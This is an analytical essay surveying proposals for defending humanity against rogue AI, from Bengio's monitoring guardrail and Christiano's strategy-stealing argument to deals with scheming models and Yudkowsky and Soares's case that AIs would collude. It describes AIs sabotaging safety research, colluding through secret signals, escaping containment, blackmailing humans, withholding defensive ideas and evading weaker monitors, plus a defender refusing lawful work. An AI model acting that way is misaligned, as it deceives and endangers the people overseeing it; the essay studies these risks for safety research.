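Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his research on deep learning, argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that regulation would never stop every careless company or criminal group, so humanity also needed defensive AIs more intelligent than rogue AIs. He proposed that independent non-profit laboratories in many democracies build them, mostly with government money, under a multilateral body that set safety standards. If one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, or one of the countries became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of about the same strength. Bengio shared Altman's fear of a single dominant AI but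 not his belief in openness. He wanted the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret, since a rogue AI could read anything they published. He also admitted that nobody knew how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe, a problem that applied to the defensive AIs too.

Bengio is now working on a more modest design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an honest AI that can serve as a guardrail for other systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case for this AI, which would monitor other models, judge what they do and block them if necessary. It would be "non-agentic", meaning it would assess actions without pursuing goals of its own. Such a guardrail protects only against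 models whose operators have installed it. It might stop an AI from going rogue, but could do little about one already running on stolen machines.

Recent events have made Bengio more worried. In September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he discussed incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged researchers who put safety first to quit.

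Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggested in 2023 that many AIs with different goals, helped by humans, could form an "AI Leviathan" and band together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. Thomas Hobbes used the name "Leviathan" for a state to which people surrender power in return for protection. Hendrycks based the idea on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how early human groups united against would-be tyrants. The members would not have to care much about people, as long as they did not want to be ruled by another AI.

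The Leviathan works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose one AI holds 40 per cent of the power and four others hold 15 per cent each. Together, the four can stop the strongest by 60 to 40, but if it wins over one of them, it leads by 55 to 45. Hendrycks warned that power often becomes concentrated in this way, and that AIs able to unite against a tyrant could also unite against people. He wanted to prevent this by keeping the AIs dependent on humans, but he thought humans would have little to offer them and that evolutionary pressure would work against the arrangement.

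His later work relies more on governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat advanced AI as a national security problem comparable to nuclear weapons. They expect rival states to deter each other from seizing AI dominance, if necessary by sabotaging each other's projects.

### Buterin's response to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, described the possible defence in more detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI gains control of the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons that spread silently through major cities. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued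 that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so that cut would bring the number below one and end the outbreak. An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles, and Buterin agrees that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

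Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would at first find many holes, but once software developers had it too, they could find the same bugs before releasing their code. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of attempts to deceive them.

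These defences work only if the hostile AI does not already control the world's police and armies, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to resist. Buterin therefore opposes building a single dominant AI and relying on it to be good. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt every wolf with a worldwide surveillance system, which a powerful AI could capture and turn against the people it protected. Well-defended communities would have something like the sanctuary that guerrillas found across a border.

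Buterin has kept to this approach. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses both "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom, and the dangers of relying too much on technology.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that building one AI hegemon should not be the only plan, but disagreed about misaligned AIs. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour. He thought people could perhaps tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned.

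### The strategy-stealing assumption

Having most of the world's resources would help defenders only if they could use those resources as effectively as a rogue AI uses its own. Christiano (2019) stated this condition precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. For any strategy that a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power.

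The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games, if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. In Christiano's version, an aligned AI copies a type of plan, so it does not have to spy on the rogue. If the best way to gain power is to invest in chip factories, the aligned AI can invest in them too and keep the profits for its users.

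Suppose that humans and their aligned AI systems hold 80 per cent of all resources and a rogue AI holds 20. The argument, which Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor, then has three steps:

1. Divide the human side into four groups with 20 per cent each, so that every group is as large as the rogue.
2. Let each group follow the same kind of strategy as the rogue.
3. Since all five players have the same resources and equally good strategies, each can expect to end up with a fifth of the total. The four human groups together can expect 80 per cent.

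The same reasoning works for any share *s*. If the human side consists of *k* out of *n* equal groups, it starts with *s* = *k*/*n* of the resources and can expect the same fraction of the eventual influence. This holds if one side's gain is the other's loss.

If the two sides divide the world, an expected share of 80 per cent means that humans keep about four-fifths of it. If the winner takes everything, it means that they have a 20 per cent chance of losing the world. In either case, the human groups could do better by working together to shut the rogue AI down.

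The result changes if the rogue is willing to risk destruction and the defender is not. If the human side's holdings are worth 80 points and the rogue's are worth 20, the rogue could demand 30 points and threaten a war with an even chance of destroying everything on both sides. People would keep an average of 40 points if they refused and the rogue carried out the threat, but 50 if they gave in, so they do better to give in when they believe the threat. The split then becomes 50/50. Any demand below 40 points would also work. People could not credibly copy this strategy, because their aim is to prevent the destruction they would be threatening.

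They might still doubt the threat and refuse, since a war would cut the rogue's own expected holdings from 20 points to 10. The threat is more believable from an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway. Buterin's armour would also make people harder to blackmail. If shelters and air filters reduced the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to 5, the largest concession worth making would fall from 40 points to 4. All these numbers are based on counting extinction as a loss of 80 points, and people who consider it worse would concede more.

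Christiano listed several ways in which the assumption could fail. The most basic is that nobody manages to build aligned AI, leaving humans unable to match a rogue AI's thinking. Humans are also physically fragile, so an AI can threaten them in ways that they cannot threaten it. People may care less about the distant future than an AI does and so compete less hard to influence that future, though he expected this to give the AI a one-time advantage rather than a growing one. In the discussion of his post, he added that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

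In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, doubted that an AI that defers to its users could compete. Users make mistakes and cannot follow every subtle plan, so an AI that respects their wishes will miss opportunities that a rogue AI would take. Christiano answered that users do not need to understand the plan. They can want the AI to gain influence for them and leave them in control of that influence, and let the AI work out how. Wei Dai thought Christiano was using a narrow idea of users' wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and a broad one to argue that it would be competitive.

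They did not settle the matter, and Wei Dai's objection seems serious. An AI with such a broad instruction has to judge for itself whether its user is still in control. It also has to be better aligned if it needs more freedom to keep up with a rogue AI.

### The offence-defence balance

A side with four times its opponent's resources can still lose if defending takes far more resources than attacking. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop a given amount of attacking effort. If it takes five dollars of defence to stop one dollar of attack, a rogue AI with 20 per cent of the world's resources could overwhelm defenders with the other 80 per cent.

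Defenders also have many places to protect. Suppose that a country has 100 vital systems, such as power grids and hospital networks, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a campaign of attacks. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them survive is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If each system is 99.9 per cent safe, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. But a few weak systems can undo this gain. If 10 of the systems are only 90 per cent safe and the other 90 are 99.9 per cent safe, the probability falls to about 32 per cent.

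Many firms depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone (2025) call these firms "trailing-edge" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Some have avoided attacks because attacking them was not worth the time. As AI makes attacks cheaper, more of them will become worthwhile targets. Buterin's prediction that developers will find their own bugs may come true for the best software companies long before it does for a small hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

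One breach would not always be a disaster. If the systems can stand in for one another, so that an attacker has to break at least five of the original 100, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 63 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Backups would help less in biology, where releasing a single pathogen could be decisive if it were dangerous enough.

All of these figures assume that the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that one AI model protects all 100, with a 1 per cent chance that it has a blind spot that lets the attacker through. The probability that every system holds is now 99 per cent, which looks far better than 37 per cent. But in the remaining 1 per cent of cases they all fail together, including the backups. A capable attacker would also make that outcome more likely by searching for the blind spot, and a flaw that exposed every system would be worth a long search.

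In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee mathematically analyse the risk that arises when many AI agents rely on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to different tasks. Part of that risk stays the same however many agents there are. Similarly, adding more monitors cannot make up for what they all fail to detect. Dividing up the network can slow the spread of a failure, but to reduce the shared risk itself, people have to prevent the harmful action in advance or stop depending on a single model.

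Nagaraj and Lee also model an arms race between AI-assisted attackers and defenders. Removing a dangerous capability from a system protects it permanently, whereas detection has to improve every time the attackers do. Their numbers are illustrative, and they assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so the paper is better evidence that shared weaknesses would undermine a defence than of the size of the danger.

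Buying from different companies may help less than it appears to. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even thousands of AI companies would use similar methods and data. Their models could then have the same blind spots.

### Whether an aligned defender would exist in time

An AI can only be relied on to defend people if it is aligned. Kokotajlo explained that in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company believes it has. Buterin's personal assistants would then be no more loyal than the AI they were supposed to guard against. Demski added that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, and that people would depend on it for their defensive technology. The AIs could fail to invent whatever might stop them, or produce a poor version of it.

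Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of rapid AI progress, thought people might catch AIs withholding good ideas for defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea missing from the AI's list, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that staff would disagree over whether the AI was hostile or merely had different priorities, and that too few would be convinced to act. Davidson conceded that a company probably would not go to so much trouble.

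His test would work best while human experts still understood the field well enough to notice what was missing. Karnofsky's limited AI could help in the same period, because it might find and fix security holes before anyone had solved alignment for stronger systems. Both ideas are reasons to build defences early.

The defender must also keep up with the misaligned AI. Kokotajlo thought aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would have been more hopeful if several companies had stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

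Being six months behind matters more when progress is faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Buterin explained that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth speeds up, the leader pulls further ahead. For example, if AI capability doubles every six months, a defender six months behind is half as capable as the leader. If it doubles every month, the defender is one sixty-fourth as capable.

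Davidson argued that six months would matter less in practice, because even a very intelligent AI would need years to build factories and other physical infrastructure on a large scale. A slightly weaker AI could use that time to prepare. This is a good reply for attacks that require an army of robots, but a much weaker one for cyberattacks, since an AI can copy malicious software around the world in minutes.

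People may also fail to build a defence that they are able to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why there was no AI that could talk people out of the delusions that conversations with AI had encouraged. He argued that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead, someone would have built such a system beforehand. One missing product is weak evidence about a war for survival, when people would have far stronger reasons to act. But they would have to act before the attack, while the danger still seemed remote to most of them.

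### A defender that has to obey the law

A rogue AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and blackmail officials. An aligned AI generally has to stay within the law, because its owners are responsible for what it does. It can legally repair its clients' computers, but it can't enter a stranger's computer to delete a rogue, even if the rogue broke in first. Police might get a warrant, though usually only for machines in their own country. A hunter/killer AI, a proposed program that would spread through networks to find and delete a rogue, would face the same legal problem. A defender on a company's servers might also refuse even lawful work because the work resembled hacking.

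Legal standing has advantages too. An aligned AI can openly ask a cloud company to close an account, a bank to freeze a payment or an electricity company to cut off a building. People are more likely to cooperate with a system that their government vouches for than with an anonymous customer. Governments could also give defenders emergency powers, though this would concentrate more power in whoever controlled them. Governments would need to prepare those powers before an attack, because officials might not know at first who was responsible, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

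*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems own property and do business through a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp". Courts could monitor what these entities acquired, and could confiscate the assets of a misaligned one and dissolve it. AIs that profited from lawful trade would also have more to lose by going rogue, and a reason to stop other AIs that threatened that trade.

The paper also considers the worry that A-corps would help a patient AI gather resources for a later betrayal. It responds that an AI would otherwise acquire resources in ways that are harder to monitor. That is a reasonable argument for keeping AI wealth where courts can see it, but courts can confiscate that wealth only while they can enforce their orders, so the rules would have to be in place before any AI was strong enough to ignore them.

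## The case for bargaining with rival AI factions

An ally does not have to share the values of the people it helps. Louis XVI ruled France as an absolute monarch and had no wish to see republics spread, but he armed the American republic because it was fighting Britain. An AI faction that cared nothing for people might likewise help them because it feared another faction. People could then survive without solving alignment, as long as at least two strong factions distrusted each other.

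This hope rests on a guess that two misaligned AIs would probably disagree with each other as well as with people, because training could produce many different unintended goals. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes a plan to put such AIs in situations where they gain by betraying each other and cooperating with humans. Pessimists answer that the AIs would make a deal with each other instead, but weak peoples have sometimes benefited from a quarrel between stronger ones.

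### Peoples who played empires against each other

The Iroquois Confederacy, an alliance of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, lived between the French in Canada and the English on the Atlantic coast. In the summer of 1701, after heavy losses in wars against the French and their Indigenous allies, its leaders promised in Montreal to stay neutral in any war between France and England. That same summer, in Albany, they gave the English king a deed to hunting grounds near the Great Lakes, much of which they did not control. For about the next half century, both empires courted the Iroquois with gifts.

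The Iroquois could not have defeated Britain or France, but they held the routes between the Hudson River and the Great Lakes, and their warriors could raid either empire's frontier. Each empire gave them gifts to keep them from joining the other. This ended when Britain began to win the Seven Years' War. In 1759 hundreds of Iroquois warriors helped the British take Fort Niagara from the French, and in 1763 France gave up Canada. By then the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had cut back the gifts, including gunpowder. The Iroquois nations later fought on both sides of the American Revolution and lost most of their land after it. By joining the winning side in 1759, the Iroquois helped remove the rival that made them valuable to Britain, although New France might well have fallen without them.

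Siam, now Thailand, did better. By the late nineteenth century Britain held Burma and much of Malaya, and France held Vietnam and Cambodia. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its lands east of the Mekong. The Siamese had hoped for British support, but Britain advised them to accept France's demands. But neither empire wanted the other on its border, and in 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of Siam's central river basin. Siam gave up more territory to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909 but kept its heartland and its independence.

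Siam's main asset was its position as a buffer between the British and French empires. Its government also kept order, traded freely with British merchants and hired advisers from several countries, so neither empire had much to gain by taking over. But Siam was not a party to the agreement of 1896, and its safety depended on both empires continuing to find the arrangement convenient. People might hold a similar position if they ran something that neither AI faction would let the other seize, such as a power grid that supplied both. They would be safe only while both factions needed the grid, and even then they might lose a good deal elsewhere.

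### When the weakest side decides the outcome

Suppose the strengths of allies add up, and faction A has a strength of 50, faction B has 45, and humans have 10. Without human help, A would beat B, but B and the humans together would beat A by 55 to 50. Both factions therefore have a reason to want human help. If humans had a strength of only 3, A would still win, by 50 to 48. Humans are pivotal, meaning they can decide the outcome, only if their strength exceeds the gap between the two factions, which is 5 here. In both cases the two factions together, with a strength of 95, would easily beat the humans.

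The sociologist Theodore Caplow set out a general theory of three-party coalitions in a 1956 paper. He assumed that each party wants to control the others and that the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker. He predicted that if the strongest party is weaker than the other two combined, the weakest will belong to whatever alliance forms. In a contest between humans and two stronger AI factions, the weaker faction would have no reason to join the stronger one, because it would become the junior partner and can already dominate the humans by itself. If the strongest party outweighs the other two combined, Caplow predicted that no alliance will form, because none could stop it. In 1957 the psychologists William Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory with a board game. When the players had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker ones teamed up most often.

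This gives humans reason to hope that they would find a partner, but less reason to hope that it would treat them well. Caplow's B wants a junior partner that it can control. After defeating A, B would have a strength of 45 against the humans' 10. Humans might therefore do better to help B survive than to help it win, so that both factions would still need them.

Humans could also lose their pivotal position even if the ratio between the factions' strengths stays the same. If both factions double in strength, A to 100 and B to 90, the gap grows to 10, and humans, whose strength is still 10, can only bring B level with A. After another doubling, the gap is 20, which is too large for humans to close. Humans would stay pivotal only if their strength grew as fast as the gap.

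In practice nobody would know these numbers. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, lists reasons an AI's strength is unusually hard to judge. Test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and each side has a reason to bluff. Humans with a strength of 10 might be unable to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 15, and so might demand too much from a faction that did not need them.

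### What humans could bring

In such a contest, humans' bargaining power would come from what an AI faction needed and could not quickly replace. At first, people would own the power plants, employ the crews who keep them running, and control the factories that make chips and spare parts. A faction running on stolen servers might value lawful access to data centres whose owners were not trying to remove it. Governments could offer legitimacy by recognising a faction's property, allowing companies to trade with it and vouching for it in public. People could also harm a faction by cutting off its electricity or bombing its data centres.

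Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much leverage of this kind is enough. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had the whole unit. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need only a fifth of the unit to live as well as before. Suppose this fifth is also enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going. An AI that does not care about people can then gain from leaving them more than a fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. If it does not need them at all, it will leave them that much only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it can produce.

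Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink. Robots could replace the people who supply an AI, and as the AI produces more, the same bomb destroys a smaller fraction of its output. This is a plausible assumption of the model, not a result. The model does show that a peaceful agreement can leave humans worse off than before AI, because what each side can demand depends on how it would fare if the talks failed. Siam's treaties were agreements of this kind.

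In these calculations the AI is a single party. If there were two factions, humans could also hurt one by helping the other. In the earlier example, human support for B turns A's victory into a defeat, which would hurt A far more than anything humans could do on their own. But a threat to change sides works only while human support can decide which faction wins.

### Deals with misaligned AIs

The most detailed proposals concern AIs still inside the company that made them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers "schemers", misaligned AIs that hide their goals and pursue them strategically. In its hypothetical scenario, a company is using a schemer to write its software in March 2028. The AI is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety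 research. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover.

An AI may gain nothing if its successor takes over, because the successor probably has different goals. The AI has to choose between helping humans and helping the successor. Humans have a large advantage as partners because they already exist and can negotiate. The successor cannot promise anything before it is trained, and once in power it might see no reason to reward an obsolete model.

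The company would ask the AI to prove that it is misaligned, to stop its sabotage and to report the security holes it has found. It would also ask for any secret signals that copies of the AI use to collude against the people they are meant to serve. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend it on anything harmless, such as computing time to work out what it values or a cause it favours. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

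Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris offer only one historical comparison, which they call potentially dubious. They compare an AI considering a deal to someone in a besieged city who thinks of betraying it in the hope of a reward from the conquerors. Such traitors have had mixed fortunes. A city might have to pay off a great many potential traitors, whereas a company might need only one AI, or a few, to come forward. The comparison also shows how different these deals are from an alliance with France, since an AI on a company's servers resembles a defector more than a foreign power. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also mentions a sanctuary for schemers that have escaped and would rather retire on an allowance than take over. Humans would then be sheltering the AI, as Pakistan sheltered refugees.

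Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, explains in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) why such deals look better when AIs are divided. Suppose humans offer a united group of AIs half of all future resources. If there is a 50 per cent chance that humans keep the promise, and the AIs halve the offer's value again because they cannot trust what they see, it is worth 12.5 per cent of future resources to them. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, but not one with much better odds, and Finnveden hesitates to offer so much for such a limited benefit.

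Suppose that twenty AIs each want power only for themselves, have a 50 per cent chance of taking over together, and would divide the winnings equally. Each can expect 2.5 per cent. If an AI is offered 5 per cent to expose the plot and thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the offer will be honoured, the offer is worth 3 per cent to it, which is still more than it expects from the takeover. A united group with the same odds would want more than half of everything to give up its attempt.

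Humans might also need only one AI to accept. If three AIs each have an independent 20 per cent chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent. In Finnveden's example, a better offer raises each AI's chance to 35 per cent, and the chance that at least one comes forward to about 73 per cent.

He nevertheless estimates that, overall, the risk of takeover would fall by only about 0.14 percentage points if a leading company promised 10 per cent of its equity to cooperative AIs. He assumes only a 20 per cent chance that AIs will often be misaligned and hide it. If they are, the benefit is about five times as large. The numbers are mostly guesses multiplied together, and he warns readers not to take them at face value.

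### Why an AI might not believe the offer

An AI that is offered a deal has good reason to suspect a trick. Its developers control what it sees and can erase its memory of a negotiation. They also test it regularly with invented situations, and an offer of money for a confession would make a good test. If it confesses and the offer is false, they may retrain it or shut it down.

Even a sincere offer may be worth little. *A taxonomy of barriers* points out that a company has no authority to promise resources that belong to future generations, and an AI could not go to court if someone emptied its bank account. A government might also object to private firms negotiating with a hostile AI. In a war, an AI faction would want to know whether one country's promise bound the others, much as the Iroquois needed to know whether a governor in Albany spoke for London.

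In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Finnveden proposes three rules for companies that want AIs to believe them:

- They should never deceive an AI about the kinds of deals they may one day want to make honestly.
- They should choose a particular string of characters and tell only the truth wherever it appears.
- They should compensate an AI that helps them and suffers for it, particularly if they had deceived it.

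Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these rules into a policy for an AI company. The company would mark honest statements with special tags and remove those tags from outside users' messages to prevent abuse. A compliance officer would review every use of the tags and publish a quarterly report. The company would keep the weights of every deployed model so that it could pay the models later. It could still use invented scenarios in most tests, but it would give up some experiments in order to be believed.

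These rules would help most if companies adopted them long before they needed them, because AIs could then read about years of kept promises in their training data. The record so far is short. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, and in one version they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. The experiment is therefore more useful as an example of a kept promise than as evidence that AIs respond to payment.

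Payment could also backfire. A company that pays $5,000 for each proof of past scheming may teach its AIs to scheme, save the evidence and sell it, as Transformer notes. The company could restrict the offer to scheming done before the announcement, but later models might expect another offer.

### Why humans might not trust a faction's promise

In a commitment problem, a bargain fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it once power has shifted. Goldstein explains this with a standard model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

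Now suppose that the AI is growing stronger and that the humans' chance of winning will soon fall to 10 per cent. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it would leave humans at most 0.28. Suppose also that this later period matters ten times as much as the present, and that a war now would settle the division for good. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 to the humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot now and 0.28 of it later, or 1 + 2.8 = 3.8. They therefore do better by fighting now, although both sides would prefer a lasting deal. The AI can foresee this and may strike first.

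AI systems could grow stronger much faster than states do, perhaps in sudden jumps. Goldstein notes that bargaining works better when power shifts gradually than when it shifts abruptly. Bargaining between AI factions would face the same problem. If B saw that it was falling behind A, it would have a reason to look for allies at once, and humans could benefit. But B's need for allies would not make its promise to treat humans well after the victory more credible.

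A second difficulty concerns limits on the fighting. Enemies often spare certain targets without any written agreement because both recognise an obvious line, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. Goldstein gives an example in which each side chooses between limited and total war:

| Your choice | The other side limits its war | The other side wages total war |
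|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If *q* is the chance that the other side will hold back, limited war is worth 0.4*q* to you and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above 50 per cent. Human enemies can reach that level of trust partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could hit in return. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Humans allied with one faction could be caught in a war in which neither faction had any reason to spare them.

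Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing lines. Governments could give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy in retaliation. They could also cap the growth of AI abilities, which would address the shift in power directly. But a cap requires control over AI development, and people facing a rogue AI would already have lost some of that control. The analysis applies to AIs with roughly human levels of power, and Goldstein accepts that a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain.

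### Legal rights, trade and payment in advance

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make some promises credible. They describe the present situation between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A peace treaty cannot solve this, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue over the breach. Giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because humans could withdraw it later.

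They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, an idea similar to the A-corp. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would lose the profits of all future trade if they went to war.

The argument depends on how long the trade will last. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and trade with humans is worth 8 a year. If the AI expects to trade for twenty years, peace is worth 160 and it has no reason to attack, but if it expects to need nothing from humans after ten years, peace is worth only 80, less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at every task may gain by leaving some tasks to humans and concentrating on the most valuable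 ones. Mohseni cites an exception from the economics writer Noah Smith. If energy can be turned into more computing, an AI could gain by starving humans and using their energy to run more AI. This seems a serious gap in the case for trade, since a faction at war would want all the electricity it could get.

Some deals need very little trust. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends giving an AI things it can check at once and people cannot take back, in exchange for things people can also check at once. In a war, humans might supply a week of electricity for the location of one of the rival's hidden servers, then repeat the exchange. A side that cheated would gain from one exchange but lose all the later ones. But repeated exchanges cannot secure what humans would want most, a promise to leave them alone afterwards, because no one could verify that the AI would keep it until it was too late.

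That promise would have the best chance if the two sides made it early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some bargains benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. A faction with an even chance of defeat might agree that the winner should leave the loser a tenth of the world. Once it was sure of winning, it would have nothing to gain by agreeing. The period for such deals could be short. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that if AI progress is fast enough, there may be almost no time between AIs that companies can control without offering them anything and AIs that no credible offer would satisfy.

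## The case that no AI would take the human side

Pessimists expect even an early and sincere offer to fail, because AI systems would be better partners for each other than humans would be. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. It argues that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the twenty would obviously cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument at greater length in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

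### The steps of the argument

Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI reliably loyal, so an AI that people build to defend themselves is probably misaligned too. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company trains its AI mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Except where the facts are easy to check, the training rewards answers that look honest as much as answers that are honest, so the AI learns to look good. The company uses an older model to monitor the new one, but the older model cannot follow the new one's thinking.

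Other companies would probably make the same mistake. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that every army will eventually need AI to defend against other armies' AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If developers train all these systems in similar ways, the American and Chinese military AIs could both be misaligned. They might then cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

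The next step in the argument is that AIs far more capable than humans would gain more from cooperating with each other than with people. Two AIs that agree on who owns what can avoid a destructive war. Humans could not fight or trade at that level, so they would add little to such an agreement, and including them would mean leaving them a great deal of land and energy. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI that robbed humans would get a bad reputation among other AIs. They think it would not, just as a farmer who collects eggs from his hens isn't seen as a thief.

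People might try to keep the AIs divided by rewarding those that inform on the others. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the supplement, compares this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths and rewarding anyone who reports a plot from a treasure chest. In the analogy, this works until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pressure on the AIs to collude to be greatest when they have almost finished helping humans build an aligned superintelligence, because completing it would permanently end the AIs' own chance of power.

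The AIs would still have to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that other AIs could read them more easily, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them. Yudkowsky has also argued that if humans did understand AIs that well, they would not need to set rival AIs against each other. They could bargain with a single AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

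The rivals would therefore divide the world between them. A reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compared humanity to the leader of a poor country who tries to play two industrial powers off against each other. The powers communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they see through the scheme. Similarly, at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming African land without the participation of any African ruler.

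### The deal in *AI 2027* and what its authors have revised

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each depend on a misaligned superintelligence by 2029 and are heavily armed against each other. The AIs help negotiate a supposed peace agreement that is really a compromise between the two of them, and a new system called Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both. Kokotajlo later said he imagined the leading AIs in each country absorbing or crushing their competitors before this point, leaving power so concentrated that a deal between two AIs could cut out everyone else.

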